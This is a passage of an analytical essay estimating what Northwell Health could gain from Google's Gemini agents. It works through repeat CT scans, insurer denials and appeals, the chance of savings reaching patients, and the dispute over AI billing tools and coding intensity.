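A hospital can still catch a repeat scan after the doctor signs the order. *Measuring the Benefits of a Regional Imaging Environment* describes an emergency room connected to a shared image archive in Ontario, Canada. Before a scan, the technologist checked whether the patient had overlapping images from elsewhere. If so, the technologist told the doctor, who decided whether those images were good enough. An agent could do the first check for every order and leave the technologist to review only the likely overlaps. This seems to fit D'Angelo's problem better than a long summary that a doctor has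 to request.

### How many of 1,000 CT scans could Northwell avoid?

Northwell's own numbers are not public, but a simple calculation shows which ones matter. Assume that 100 of every 1,000 CT orders are repeats, that the hospital can reach the earlier report for half of them, and that doctors cancel 30% of the repeats whose earlier report they see. Then:

1,000 × 10% × 50% × 30% = 15 scans avoided

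All three percentages are assumptions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value | Where the value comes from | Scans avoided per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that are repeats | 3.8% | CT scans in Rochester | 5.7 |
| | 14.7% | Patients at two unaffiliated emergency departments | 22 |
| Repeats with a reachable report | 34% | Two-thirds of hospital pairs connected, but half of patient matches fail | 10 |
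| | 67% | Two-thirds of hospital pairs connected, and every match succeeds | 20 |
| Reachable repeats that doctors cancel | 7% | Connected compared with unconnected hospitals in Medicare data | 3.5 |
| | 20% | Same hospital compared with unconnected hospitals | 10 |
| | 56% | Residents in El Paso who said imaging requests would change | 28 |

The sourced values are imperfect substitutes for the assumptions. The 14.7% is probably too high for all CT orders, because it covers only people who visited two emergency departments. The 67% is the share of hospital pairs, rather than patients, that were connected in Adler-Milstein and colleagues' data (1,998 of 2,980). The 34% applies the Pew Charitable Trusts' estimate that matching can fail half the time. The 7% comes from a difference that was not statistically significant, so the true value could be zero.

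The hospital avoids about one scan per 1,000 CT orders if every input has its lowest value, and 55 if every input has its highest. I don't expect either extreme. Most of the plausible results are below 30 per 1,000, or 3% of CT orders.

The calculation also doesn't account for doctors who already know about the earlier scan. In El Paso, the reviewers agreed that the treating doctor had known about the earlier visit in 16 cases and had not known in 16, and they disagreed about most of the rest. If half of Northwell's doctors already know about the earlier scan and want another one anyway, the agent would prevent seven or eight scans instead of 15.

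Northwell could measure the agent's effect by giving its results to a random half of emergency doctors and comparing the two groups over the same months, so that the move to Epic would affect both. If repeats fell from 10% of CT orders to 8.5%, Northwell would need about 5,900 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If they fell only to 9.65%, as in the 7% row, it would need more than 110,000. A single hospital could probably detect the larger effect within a year but not the smaller one.

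### Radiation, waiting time and missed diagnoses

Avoiding a repeat scan can help a patient even if it saves little money. A CT of the abdomen and pelvis gives a radiation dose of roughly eight millisieverts, about as much as a person gets from natural sources in two to three years. The patient in D'Angelo's example would have had that dose five times. Avoiding a scan also spares a patient the wait for the scan and its report, the small risk of a reaction to contrast dye, and the chance of a harmless finding that leads to more tests. Other patients can use the scanner sooner.

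The cancer risk from one CT scan is small. Smith-Bindman and colleagues projected in 2025 that the 93 million CT scans performed in the United States in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or slightly more than one per 1,000 scans. The estimate depends on a model of how low doses affect the body, and the risk is higher for children than for older adults. If the estimate is right, avoiding 15 scans per 1,000 orders would prevent about one cancer per 60,000 orders.

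Skipping a needed scan can harm a patient much sooner than radiation from the scan would. Suppose that one in 100 of the cancelled scans would have shown something urgent, such as a burst appendix or a blocked bowel. At 15 cancellations per 1,000 orders, doctors would miss or delay one such diagnosis for every 6,700 orders. That is nine times as often as radiation from the cancelled scans would have caused a cancer. The two harms would be equally common if about one in 900 cancelled scans would have found something urgent.

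The one-in-100 figure is invented. Doctors may well do better if they cancel only when the patient is stable and the earlier scan answers the question. They may do worse if the summary omits the radiologist's recommendation for another scan, or if the report belongs to a different patient. Besides counting avoided scans, Northwell should therefore follow patients for perhaps 30 days after a doctor cancels their scan, and check how many returned, had the scan after all, or turned out to have something the scan would have shown.

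## Handling insurers' approvals and denials

D'Angelo also cited the cost of the 400 or so Northwell employees who contest insurers' denials. "We overturn over 90% of them, but that's a big labor cost," he told Gioino.

### What the 90% refers to

D'Angelo could have meant 90% of all the denials Northwell receives or 90% of those it appeals. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, shows that the two can differ widely. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare that covered 33 million people in 2024, insurers denied 7.7% of prior authorization requests at least in part. Only 11.5% of those denials led to an appeal, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

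| For every 1,000 denials | Appealed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 115 | 93 |
| Northwell, if it appeals at the national rate and wins 90% of appeals | 115 | 104 |
| Northwell, if it overturns 90% of all denials | At least 900 | 900 |

With a department of 400, Northwell almost certainly appeals more than one denial in nine. Winning 90% of its appeals would be good but much less remarkable than overturning 90% of all denials, since the success rate of appeals in KFF's data ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Northwell most likely contests the denials it thinks are worth contesting and wins about 90% of those.

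The comparison is loose. KFF's data cover requests made before care but not claims for care already given, as Becker's Payer Issues' *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024* points out. Northwell's staff probably spend much of their time on those claims, for example when an insurer refuses to pay for a hospital stay after the patient has gone home. Sometimes they only need to correct a code and resubmit the bill, which Northwell may count as overturning a denial.

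A high success rate for appeals can mean that insurers refuse care they should have approved. KFF notes that it can also mean the original request lacked the required documents. An agent could prevent many denials caused by missing documents by finding them in time, but when an insurer wrongly refuses care, it can only make the appeal quicker.

### From the first request to the appeal

Federal law bars most insurers from requiring approval before emergency care, so the CT scan in D'Angelo's example would not need it. Approval is more likely to matter a week later, when the man with abdominal pain sees the stomach specialist and she wants an MRI of his small bowel.

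Her staff first check whether his plan is active and whether it requires approval for the MRI. The agent can look this up, but only in the data the insurer supplies. *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), a report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, names delays in enrollment data as an obstacle. If the man changed jobs last week, the agent may check the wrong plan.

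The next step is to send the insurer evidence. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation described how staff at Duke's health system did this by hand for certain medicines, sending progress notes, scan reports and laboratory results without picking out the parts the insurer needed. Google's agent would instead search the chart for the relevant facts, such as how long the pain has lasted and what the CT at NYU Langone found. Insurers often want a simpler test before they approve an MRI, so a missing outside record could lead to the man being denied approval as well as to a repeat scan.

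The agent then compares the evidence with the insurer's policy. If the policy requires six weeks of symptoms and an earlier CT or ultrasound, the agent would put a dated note beside the first requirement and the NYU Langone report beside the second. It could still make a mistake by using last year's policy or by counting an older stomach illness towards the six weeks.

If no note records when the pain began, the agent should flag the gap before the request goes out, so that the specialist can ask the man. Inventing a plausible date would be much worse than leaving the gap, because the hospital would be giving an insurer false information.

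The specialist decides whether the MRI is still the right test, and she or her staff check the file before it goes to the insurer. It is unclear whether the agent can itself send the file through an insurer's website.

If the insurer denies approval, the agent can draft an appeal from the chart. A person has to decide whether the appeal is worth making, check the letter and sign it. When the insurer says a document is missing, the reply is simple. When it says an MRI is unnecessary, the specialist may need to call the insurer's doctor and argue the case. If the appeal fails, the patient can usually ask for an independent review.

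A new Indiana law suggests that an insurer's approval does not reliably lead to payment. Michelle Fenoughty of Hendricks Regional Health said in a discussion published by the American Hospital Association (2025) that the law stops insurers from revoking approvals.

### The insurer's side

The person who receives the specialist's request may also be using Gemini for healthcare, but the agent only organizes the case and a person decides. In Medicare Advantage, a qualified clinician must review any refusal on medical grounds. The rules set no minimum time for this review, so a clinician who accepts the agent's findings in a few seconds could still comply.

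If the insurer paid for the man's scan in Queens, it has a record of the scan in its claims data, even though the report never reached Northwell. Prior authorization therefore already gives insurers a way to catch repeat scans when those scans are planned.

Google has sold to insurers for years. Google Cloud (2023) introduced software that turned the documents in an approval request into data that insurers' staff could search and compare. The approval process took an average of 10 days at the time, according to the federal agency that runs Medicare.

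### How much time the paperwork takes

Three figures for doctors' workload appear in coverage of the launch, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 hours a week for each physician, on about 40 requests | American Medical Association | Prior authorization, including time spent by the physician's staff |
| 20 minutes at the computer for every 10 with a patient | D'Angelo | Writing notes, looking up old data and tracking things down |
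| Nearly 28 hours a week for each clinician | Google Cloud and The Harris Poll | All administrative tasks |

The only figure specifically about insurers is the one Gioino quotes from the American Medical Association, which works out to about 20 minutes per request. The numbers are doctors' own estimates, and the association represents doctors and campaigns against prior authorization.

Even so, the figure suggests that D'Angelo's 400 employees may do the smaller part of Northwell's insurance work. At that rate, the roughly 5,000 outpatient physicians Northwell counted in 2025 and their staff would spend 65,000 hours a week on requests, equal to about 1,600 full-time jobs. If the true burden were a quarter of that, requests would still take as much labor as the denial department provides.

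D'Angelo's ratio is one executive's estimate. Gioino adds that much of the computer time is spent on insurers. But the tasks D'Angelo lists mostly involve records, and a doctor would have to do many of them even if no insurer were involved.

Google's figure comes from Google Cloud's *Measuring the administrative burden on U.S. healthcare workers* (2024). Harris surveyed 821 people who work for healthcare providers, including executives and office staff. Respondents selected the administrative tasks they did each week and entered the hours for each. Harris added up the hours and capped the total at 60. Adding up separate guesses for many small tasks can easily overstate the total.

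The tasks ranged from scheduling and billing to ordering supplies. Clinicians spent 3.8 hours a week maintaining patient records and 2.8 documenting procedures and treatments. None of the tasks was reconciling information held in different systems, so Kurian described the 28 hours incorrectly. According to Newsroom America's summary, Google's other launch post correctly refers to paperwork and administrative tasks.

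*How gen AI can help doctors and nurses ease their administrative workloads* (Gupta, 2024) also described the survey correctly, but called the hours "lost." That label would also apply to the 36 hours a week that insurers' claims staff spend on administrative work, even though that work is their job.

### What the denial department costs

Northwell has not published the department's budget. If each employee costs $90,000 a year in pay and benefits, which is an assumption, then:

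400 × $90,000 = $36 million a year

A 25% saving would be worth $9 million, or the cost of 100 employees. Northwell's operating budget is $22.6 billion, according to The Conference Board's *John D'Angelo, MD*. The whole department would account for about 0.16% of that budget, and the saving for about 0.04%.

Whether 25% is realistic depends on how the staff spend their day. An agent can help most with finding evidence and drafting letters, and less with phone calls or deciding which cases to contest. The figures in the table come from multiplying two assumed shares.

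| Time spent finding evidence and drafting | Part of that time saved, after checking the agent's work | Total saving | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | $4.5 million |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | $9 million |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | $17.6 million |

Northwell would see this money only if it employed fewer people in the department or avoided hiring more, and Google's fees would reduce the amount. Hospitals often say they don't intend to cut jobs. HealthLeaders reports that Beth Israel Lahey Health, in Massachusetts, is moving billing staff out of data entry rather than replacing them. Northwell gained seven hospitals through Nuvance, so it might use an agent to handle more denials with the same staff.

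Cheaper appeals can also create work. HealthLeaders reports that Moffitt, a cancer center in Florida, used AI to cut the cost of an appeal over medical necessity from $50 to $5. It then began appealing small claims that it used to write off, and collected $500,000 in less than a year. If half of appeals succeed, that cut lowers the break-even size of a claim from $100 to $10, so many more claims are worth appealing. Northwell's department could therefore bring in more money and still need 400 people.

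### Results from Northwell, Highmark and Waystar

Northwell already uses AI agents to prepare authorizations. The agents come from Ascertain, a company that Northwell's venture arm helped launch. Richard Mulry, who runs that arm, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Northwell puts AI agents to work* that the agents had cut the time to generate an authorization for a transfer to a nursing facility from two hours to six seconds.

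Six seconds cannot include a case manager's check or the wait for the insurer's answer. Healthcare Innovation's *Northwell Health Pilots, Invests in AI-Based Case Management Solution* (2025) reports that Northwell took part in Ascertain's $10 million funding round, so it also has a financial interest in the result. Still, a large time saving is believable because these requests are repetitive and follow written rules. Denials are harder, and Mulry said Northwell was still exploring how an agent could help reduce them by interpreting rules that need more judgment.

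Northwell has tried to automate this work before. eMarketer's *Northwell Health turns to AI to improve revenue cycle management* described a plan, made when Northwell had 22 hospitals, to use software called CLiX on claims denials. No results are known. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Northwell CFO*, Michele Cusack said Northwell mainly used robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps such as copying a number from one screen to another. If the department shrinks, it will be hard to tell how much Google's software contributed.

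Highmark Health is a useful comparison because it owns both an insurer and hospitals. Its president, Karen Hanlon, told Gioino that when Highmark asked its clinicians what to fix after prior authorization, they said to keep working on prior authorization. Fierce Healthcare's *Google Cloud unveils tools to build multi-agent AI systems* (2025) reports that Highmark's chief data officer listed prior authorization among the company's "bigger bets" on AI agents.

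Highmark has announced much broader results. It says that Sidekick, an internal assistant built with Google's tools, produced $27.9 million in value in 2025. *Google Cloud Showcases Agentic AI Healthcare Partnerships* (Pennic, 2026) reports that employees sent it more than six million prompts for 74 uses, including simulated focus groups. Highmark has more than 40,000 employees, so the claimed value is less than $700 per employee. The total isn't broken down by use, and MedCity News' *CVS, Humana & More Are Turning to Google's AI Models* attributes it to productivity and efficiency, which may not mean that Highmark spent less.

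Waystar, the billing software company that is adding tools to Gemini for healthcare, claims much larger effects. It says its AI has prevented more than $15 billion in denied claims and cut the time spent on appeals by about 90%. MedCity News counts the $15 billion from the start of Waystar's work with Google in 2024, while Pennic says it took less than a year. To count a prevented denial, Waystar has to estimate what the insurer would otherwise have done, and some of the claims it corrected might have been paid anyway or succeeded on appeal. A 90% saving across Northwell's department would be worth $32 million a year, but that figure is not a good basis for a budget because Waystar has not published its method.

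Nationally, however, hospitals wrote off $132 billion, nearly 18% more than a year earlier, despite spending more on billing technology, according to data from the consulting firm Kodiak reported by TechTarget. The total includes bills that patients did not pay, and it might have been higher without AI. But there is no evidence in the total that the tools have reduced hospitals' overall losses.

Duke has chosen better measures for its own assistant, which reads charts and prepares approval requests and appeals for particular medicines. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation lists the time to complete a request, the denial rate, the turnaround time for appeals and the staff time required. With the same measures, Northwell could tell whether it was preventing denials or only appealing them faster.

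### AI against AI

Hospitals and insurers could both spend money on AI and still have the same disputes, only faster. By July 2025, hospital finance managers were already discussing how to answer insurers' AI with their own, according to *An AI For An AI* (DeFreitas, 2025), a report from an industry conference. Startups now also use AI to appeal denials for patients, and Becker's Hospital Review called them a third player in an "arms race."

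Insurers are investing heavily in AI. In July 2026 Optum announced that it would use Anthropic's Claude in claims processing, as part of a $3 billion AI program at its parent, UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth faces lawsuits alleging that earlier automated tools led to improper Medicare Advantage denials (Pennic, 2026, *Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude*). Optum says clinicians can accept, edit or dismiss the new system's suggestions.

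Medicare is also testing AI reviews. Since January 2026, its WISeR program has required prior authorization for a few services in traditional Medicare in six states, including New Jersey but not New York. The companies reviewing the requests can earn a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to deny them.

It is less certain that insurers' AI has already increased denials. The American Hospital Association's *Revolutionizing Revenue-Cycle Management Efficiency with AI* says AI has contributed to an increase, but the association represents hospitals. *Integrating human-enabled AI emerges as key consideration for revenue cycle*, an article from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, says that insurers using AI sometimes deny claims at 16 times the typical rate, but a company that sells billing software sponsored the discussion on which the article is based.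 The number may come from a 2024 Senate report, which found that Humana denied requests for care after a hospital stay at more than 16 times its overall rate. That finding compares denial rates for different kinds of care, not AI with human reviewers.

KFF's figures show no surge in the denial rate through 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. The figures exclude claims for care already given and end before much of the recent investment in AI agents.

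Automating appeals might reduce denials. About 91% of Medicare Advantage denials stood in 2024, mostly because nobody appealed, so a weak denial usually saved the insurer money. If hospitals could appeal every denial for $5, weak denials would save insurers much less, and insurers would have to review them a second time. Insurers might then issue fewer denials. They might also ask for more documents, or use AI to reject appeals as quickly as hospitals can send them. Nobody yet has good evidence about which response will be more common.

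### Federal rules and insurers' promises

Hospitals and insurers would have fewer disputes if both knew the requirements before the doctor made a request. A federal rule that took effect in April 2024 moves Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and certain other plans in that direction. Since January 2026, most of these plans have had seven days to decide an ordinary request, down from 14 for Medicare Advantage, and they must give a specific reason for a refusal.

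The more important part of the rule is due in January 2027. Covered insurers must then provide a connection that lets a hospital's software check whether a treatment needs approval, look up which documents the insurer requires, send the request and receive the answer. For the man's MRI, the agent or Epic could get the current requirements directly from the insurer instead of searching for a policy document that may be out of date. This should prevent many denials over missing documents, but it won't settle a disagreement about whether he needs the MRI.

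In June 2025 all the major Medicare Advantage insurers also voluntarily pledged to make prior authorization easier, partly through technology, according to Fierce Healthcare's *KFF*. The American Hospital Association sounded doubtful that autumn, asking in *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025) what hospitals could do if insurers did not keep their promise. Since then, health plans have cut prior authorizations by 11%, or about 6.5 million requests, according to *Moving Prior Authorization Toward Real-Time, Data-Driven Decisions* by Productive Edge, which sells technology services to the industry.

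Insurers that require fewer requests may still deny just as many, because the requests they drop may be ones they nearly always approved. In KFF's data, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance only 4.2%, but Elevance required three times as many requests per member, so both denied about 13 for every 100 members.

Some insurers waive prior authorization for doctors and hospitals with a good record, a practice called gold carding. If insurers do reverse more than 90% of the denials that Northwell contests, Northwell has a strong argument for such an exemption. The exemption would save more labor than an agent that fills in the forms.

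Neither the federal rule nor gold carding will end most of the department's work. The rule does not apply to most employer plans, to plans sold on New York's own insurance exchange, or to medicines. It governs requests made before treatment, so it does little when an insurer refuses to pay afterwards.

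## Working out whether patients pay less

The lower medical bills in the headline of Gioino's article could happen in three ways. A patient who avoids a scan gets no bill for it. If people use less care, insurers and employers may charge lower premiums. If Northwell spends less on paperwork, it may accept lower prices from insurers. Only the first happens without anyone deciding to pass the money on, and even then the patient may save little.

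### When a patient avoids a scan

Suppose the insurer covering the man with abdominal pain has agreed to pay Northwell $800 for a CT scan (an invented price). The doctor relies on the NYU Langone report instead of ordering a scan and sends him home, so Northwell doesn't bill for one. How much the patient saves depends on his insurance.

| His position when he arrives | He saves | His insurer or employer saves |
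|---|---|---|
| He has not used up his deductible, the amount he pays each year before insurance contributes | $800 | $0 |
| He has used it up and pays 20% of further costs | $160 | $640 |
| He pays a flat fee for an emergency visit, scans included | $0 | $800 |
| He has reached the yearly limit on what he must pay | $0 | $800 |

The first row can overstate how much he saves. If he needs an operation in the autumn, he will pay the rest of his deductible then, so avoiding the scan will only have delayed the expense. Patients on Medicaid usually pay little or nothing for a scan, so nearly all the savings from avoiding one would go to the state and federal governments.

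If the hospital admits him, the insurer may pay a fixed amount for the whole stay. In that case, doing one fewer scan doesn't change what the insurer pays, and it usually doesn't change what he pays either. Northwell saves the cost of performing the scan.

### When people use less care

Insurers set premiums in advance, so they initially keep whatever they save on scans during the year. Federal law requires them to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care, depending on the type of plan, or refund the difference. Savings from a large and lasting fall in claims should therefore eventually reach the people who pay premiums. But about two-thirds of Americans with insurance through work are in plans where the employer pays the claims itself. The employer then gets the savings, and can use them to cut workers' contributions or raise their pay, or can keep them.

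KFF's *Workers Now Pay $7,471 on Average Annually for Family Health Coverage* (2026) shows that workers' average contribution to a family premium rose by $621, or 9%, in a year. Appleby's *Job-Based Health Plan Costs Rise, With Little Relief in Sight* (2026) reports that the whole premium rose by only 5%, to $28,303. Workers pay about 26% of the premium but bore nearly half of the increase, and 44% of large employers told KFF that they had raised workers' share. Employers evidently pass on increases readily but may be slower to pass on savings.

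Family premiums have also risen faster than prices in general, by 28% since 2021 compared with inflation of 22.8% (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000*). Even if an agent reduced claims, a family's premium would probably still rise, but by slightly less.

### When Northwell spends less on paperwork

Savings on labor go through the most steps before they reach patients. Northwell gets the money first, and the insurer gets some of it only if Northwell accepts a lower price when they next negotiate, which may be years away. The insurer or employer then has to pass the lower price on to workers.

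Northwell has good reasons to keep the money. In 2025 it took in $20 billion and spent $19.8 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Northwell posts 1.2% operating margin in 2025*. That left an operating income of $248 million, or 1.2% of revenue, down from 1.6% the year before. Patient care brought in $17.8 billion, and salaries and benefits cost $12.6 billion. The accounts include Nuvance only from 7 May, when the merger closed.

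In its financial report, Northwell blames its result on staff shortages, inflation and "payer pressures". Its plans to improve it include new revenue, better billing and lower expenses. These are normal aims for a hospital system with a thin margin, but they suggest that Northwell would use savings to strengthen its own finances before it lowered prices. As a nonprofit it has no shareholders to pay, so patients could benefit through more nurses or shorter waits while their bills stayed the same. HCA, another launch customer, is a for-profit company with an operating margin of 12.6% in the third quarter of 2025, according to *From -1.6% to 16.8%: 20 health systems ranked by operating margins* in Becker's Hospital Review.

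In October 2026, Northwell eliminated what it called a "limited number" of positions (Ocasio, 2026, *Northwell Health lays off 'limited number' of workers across the organization*). Northwell did not say how many or which ones, and no public information connects the cuts to AI.

### How much waste there is to remove

Gioino quotes the American Hospital Association's estimate that administration takes 25% to 35% of US health spending. The estimate comes from the association's *Making Health Care More Affordable* (2026), which gives no method or source for it. The category is broad, covering record software, quality reporting and cybersecurity as well as billing and prior authorization. Several of the association's proposed remedies would require insurers and regulators to change, rather than the hospitals it represents.

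National health spending was projected to reach $5.7 trillion in 2025, according to federal figures reported by ASHE, a society for hospital engineers. The association's range would therefore mean $1.4 trillion to $2 trillion a year. Two months later, the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) put administrative spending at "more than $1 trillion", citing a 2023 paper. The two statements don't strictly conflict, but only the lower figure has a source. A 2022 research brief in the journal Health Affairs gave a range of 15% to 30% and described at least half of administrative spending as likely to be wasteful.

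Much of this money is beyond what an agent at Northwell could affect. According to TechTarget, the association estimates that hospitals spent $43 billion pursuing payment from insurers in 2025, or about 0.8% of national health spending.

Duplication and poor coordination account for less waste than D'Angelo's argument might suggest. The best-known estimate of American healthcare waste, a 2019 JAMA review by Shrank, Rogstad and Parekh, put the total at $760 billion to $935 billion a year. Poor coordination of care accounted for $27 billion to $78 billion, and overtreatment and low-value care for $76 billion to $101 billion. Repeat scans are only a small part of these two figures, which also include avoidable hospital admissions and unnecessary medicines. Administrative complexity cost $266 billion, and excessive prices $231 billion to $241 billion. Two of the three authors worked for Humana,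 an insurer, so the review isn't fully independent either.

### A yearly balance for Northwell

A rough comparison of costs and savings for one year needs several made-up numbers, because Northwell hasn't published how many CT scans it does or what it pays Google. Constantin mentions a per-seat fee, and the closest public price is for Gemini Enterprise, the workplace product on which the healthcare version is built. Google launched Gemini Enterprise in October 2025 at $30 or more per user per month for large organizations. The healthcare version may cost more.

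The balance assumes 10,000 users among Northwell's 105,000 employees, 500,000 CT orders a year, and three million patients. The patient figure is higher than Google Cloud's count of more than two million because that count predates the Nuvance merger. Avoided scans range from 3.5 to 28 per 1,000 orders, the lowest and highest single-input results in the earlier calculation. Labor savings come from the range for the $36 million denial department. The cautious column combines small savings with high costs, and the hopeful column does the opposite.

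| Millions of dollars in the first full year | Cautious | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| Labor saved on denials | +4.50 | +17.60 |
| Google's fee, at $60 or $30 per user per month | −7.20 | −3.60 |
| Training, four hours or two per user at $75 an hour | −3.00 | −1.50 |
| Integration, testing and support | −5.00 | −2.00 |
| Doctors' extra reading time, one minute or none per CT order at $150 an hour | −1.25 | 0 |
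| Income lost on avoided scans, after saving $100 per scan in supplies and labor | −0.35 | −9.80 |
| **Northwell's result** | **−12.30** | **+0.70** |
| Saved by patients, insurers, employers and government, at $300 or $800 per scan | +0.53 | +11.20 |
| **Everyone together** | **−11.78** | **+11.90** |
| **Everyone together, per patient** | **−$3.93** | **+$3.97** |

The hopeful column is based on the assumption that doctors read summaries in time they would otherwise have spent searching the chart. Neither column includes a value for any further time doctors save. If they use that time to see more patients, Northwell earns more and insurers spend more.

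The result is a gain or loss of around $4 per patient, while Northwell receives nearly $6,000 per patient in revenue. Even in the hopeful column, Northwell barely breaks even, because the avoided scans cost it more than half of what it saves on denials. The savings from those scans go to the people who would have paid for them, who don't pay for the software.

The largest item missing from the table is prior authorization work in doctors' offices. The American Medical Association estimates that this work takes 13 hours a week per physician. Saving a tenth of that time for 5,000 outpatient physicians would be worth about $15 million a year, or $5 per patient. If the work actually takes a quarter of the estimated time, the saving falls to less than $4 million. The table also leaves out Epic because Northwell is paying for it anyway. Epic's $1.2 billion cost, spread over ten years, comes to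 about $40 per patient per year.

Under the hopeful estimate, the saving on scans equals 0.063% of Northwell's patient revenue. If a family got all its care from Northwell, and everyone passed the saving on in full, its premium would fall by about $18. The worker's share of that would be less than $5, compared with this year's increase of $621.

### Why an avoided scan can cost the hospital money

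Under fee-for-service, a hospital earns money for each test, visit or procedure. The scanner and the building cost the same whether or not one more patient has a scan, so each avoided scan reduces Northwell's income by most of the scan's price. In the hopeful column, the loss from avoided scans would equal about 4% of Northwell's 2025 operating income. The American Hospital Association itself lists payment incentives that "reward volume over value" among the causes of waste. A skeptic could reasonably doubt that a hospital will work hard to find unnecessary scans.

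D'Angelo has still made the argument publicly, and Northwell has some reasons to mean it. Emergency doctors generally don't earn more by ordering a CT. Crowded emergency rooms lose patients who give up waiting, and patients who don't need a scan can leave sooner. When an insurer pays a fixed amount for an admission, Northwell saves money by skipping unnecessary tests.

A hospital can also give the empty scanner slot to someone on the waiting list. That person gets a scan sooner and Northwell recovers the revenue, but total spending doesn't fall.

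The incentive would be different if Northwell received a fixed yearly sum for each patient or kept a share of what it saved an insurer. Highmark has a stronger incentive to lower spending because its insurance arm keeps some of the money its hospitals save. Northwell once had its own insurer, CareConnect, but announced in 2017 that it would close it. It's unclear how much of Northwell's revenue now comes from contracts that reward lower spending, so it's hard to judge how strongly the incentives work against D'Angelo's aim.

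### Prices may matter more than scans

A larger objection is that American care is expensive mainly because each service costs so much. The research organization RAND found that in 2022 private insurers paid hospitals 254% of what Medicare would have paid for the same care, and more than 300% in New York. Cooper and colleagues (2019) found that hospitals without local competitors charged private insurers 12% more than hospitals in markets with at least four. Northwell has many competitors, but its 39% share of the Long Island market makes it hard for insurers to leave it out of their networks.

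KFF's chief executive, Drew Altman, named hospital prices among the reasons he expected premiums to rise faster in 2026, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). But in reply to a critical report, the American Hospital Association (2026) called hospitals "largely price takers, not price setters", and said that Medicare and Medicaid pay too little and that drug costs are soaring. The description is accurate for Medicare and Medicaid, which set their own rates, but less convincing for private insurers, which have to bargain with large systems such as Northwell.

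The volume of care matters too. The American Hospital Association's *Costs of Caring* (2026) reports that the number of inpatients rose by 5.3% in 2025, and Americans have more CT scans per person than people in most rich countries, so reducing repeat scans would be worthwhile. But if Northwell lowered all its prices by 1%, patients and insurers would save $178 million a year, about 15 times the combined gain in the hopeful column. Northwell could do this without AI, although it would use up most of its operating income.

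Higher prices could also cancel out a saving on scans. A hospital that performs fewer scans but has the same fixed costs may ask insurers to pay more per scan, and insurers may agree if the hospital has strong bargaining power.

### Fuller records can raise bills

The summary that mentions an earlier CT may also mention kidney disease recorded in another hospital's notes. If the doctor takes the disease into account and writes it down, the hospital may be able to bill for a more serious case. The higher bill is legitimate if the patient has the disease and it affected the care. Upcoding means billing for a more serious condition or a more complex service than the record justifies.

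The evidence so far comes mostly from AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded conversations, and from software that suggests billing codes. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 physicians in San Francisco who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (the units Medicare uses to price doctors' work) a week, worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. Insurers denied their claims no more often than before.

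Most of this increase probably came from extra visits. Adopters saw 0.8 more patients a week and billed only 0.04 more units per visit. Higher billing per visit could explain the whole increase only for a physician with about 45 visits a week, far more than physicians in the study had. Physicians also chose whether to use the scribe, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

Other reported gains are larger. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports that the Peterson Health Technology Institute found that one health system earned $1,004 more per provider each month. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite an account published by the scribe's supplier, which reported an 11% rise in billed physician work at Riverside Health in Virginia. They note that such a rise need not be upcoding, because busy doctors often leave real conditions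 out of their notes.

Even the smaller San Francisco gain would bring in $15 million a year across Northwell's outpatient physicians, which is more than the savings on scans in the hopeful column.

### The dispute over AI and coding

Insurers say the problem is already visible in hospital bills. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) uses claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans with about 62 million members. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and the researchers attributed a fifth of the rise to hospitals recording more serious conditions without a matching increase in treatment.

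Their clearest example is anemia caused by blood loss in childbirth. In the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025. Blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with an especially steep rise and judged that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

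The researchers selected these hospitals because their coding had grown, so a steep rise in the group is no surprise. Some of the rise may also be catching up with the other hospitals, which started at 7.9%. But catching up cannot explain all of it, because those hospitals ended at only 8.2%. The study provides good evidence that some hospitals overused the code, but much weaker evidence that AI was responsible, because the researchers relied on the timing and did not measure which hospitals used AI.

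Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* gives a national estimate of $2.3 billion. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, reports a newer Blue Cross figure of $942 million through 2025. The estimates may cover different claims, but neither is large relative to national spending. Fortune (2026) covered the anemia findings in June, five months before its article about Northwell's hopes for lower bills.

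Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association says a standard measure of severity rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. It also accuses insurers of exaggerating their members' illnesses to get more from Medicare. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), a hospital-side expert said the new codes reflect more accurate records. The companies that sell the tools blame the billing system, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). They have a point, since the software brings in more money only because the system pays more for longer lists of diagnoses.

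Insurers can also recover the extra money by paying less for claims. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly supported them. Dai and colleagues expect employers and workers to pay higher premiums until insurers cut fees or lower such claims. Hospitals that did not adopt the tools could then face lower fees without having received the extra income.

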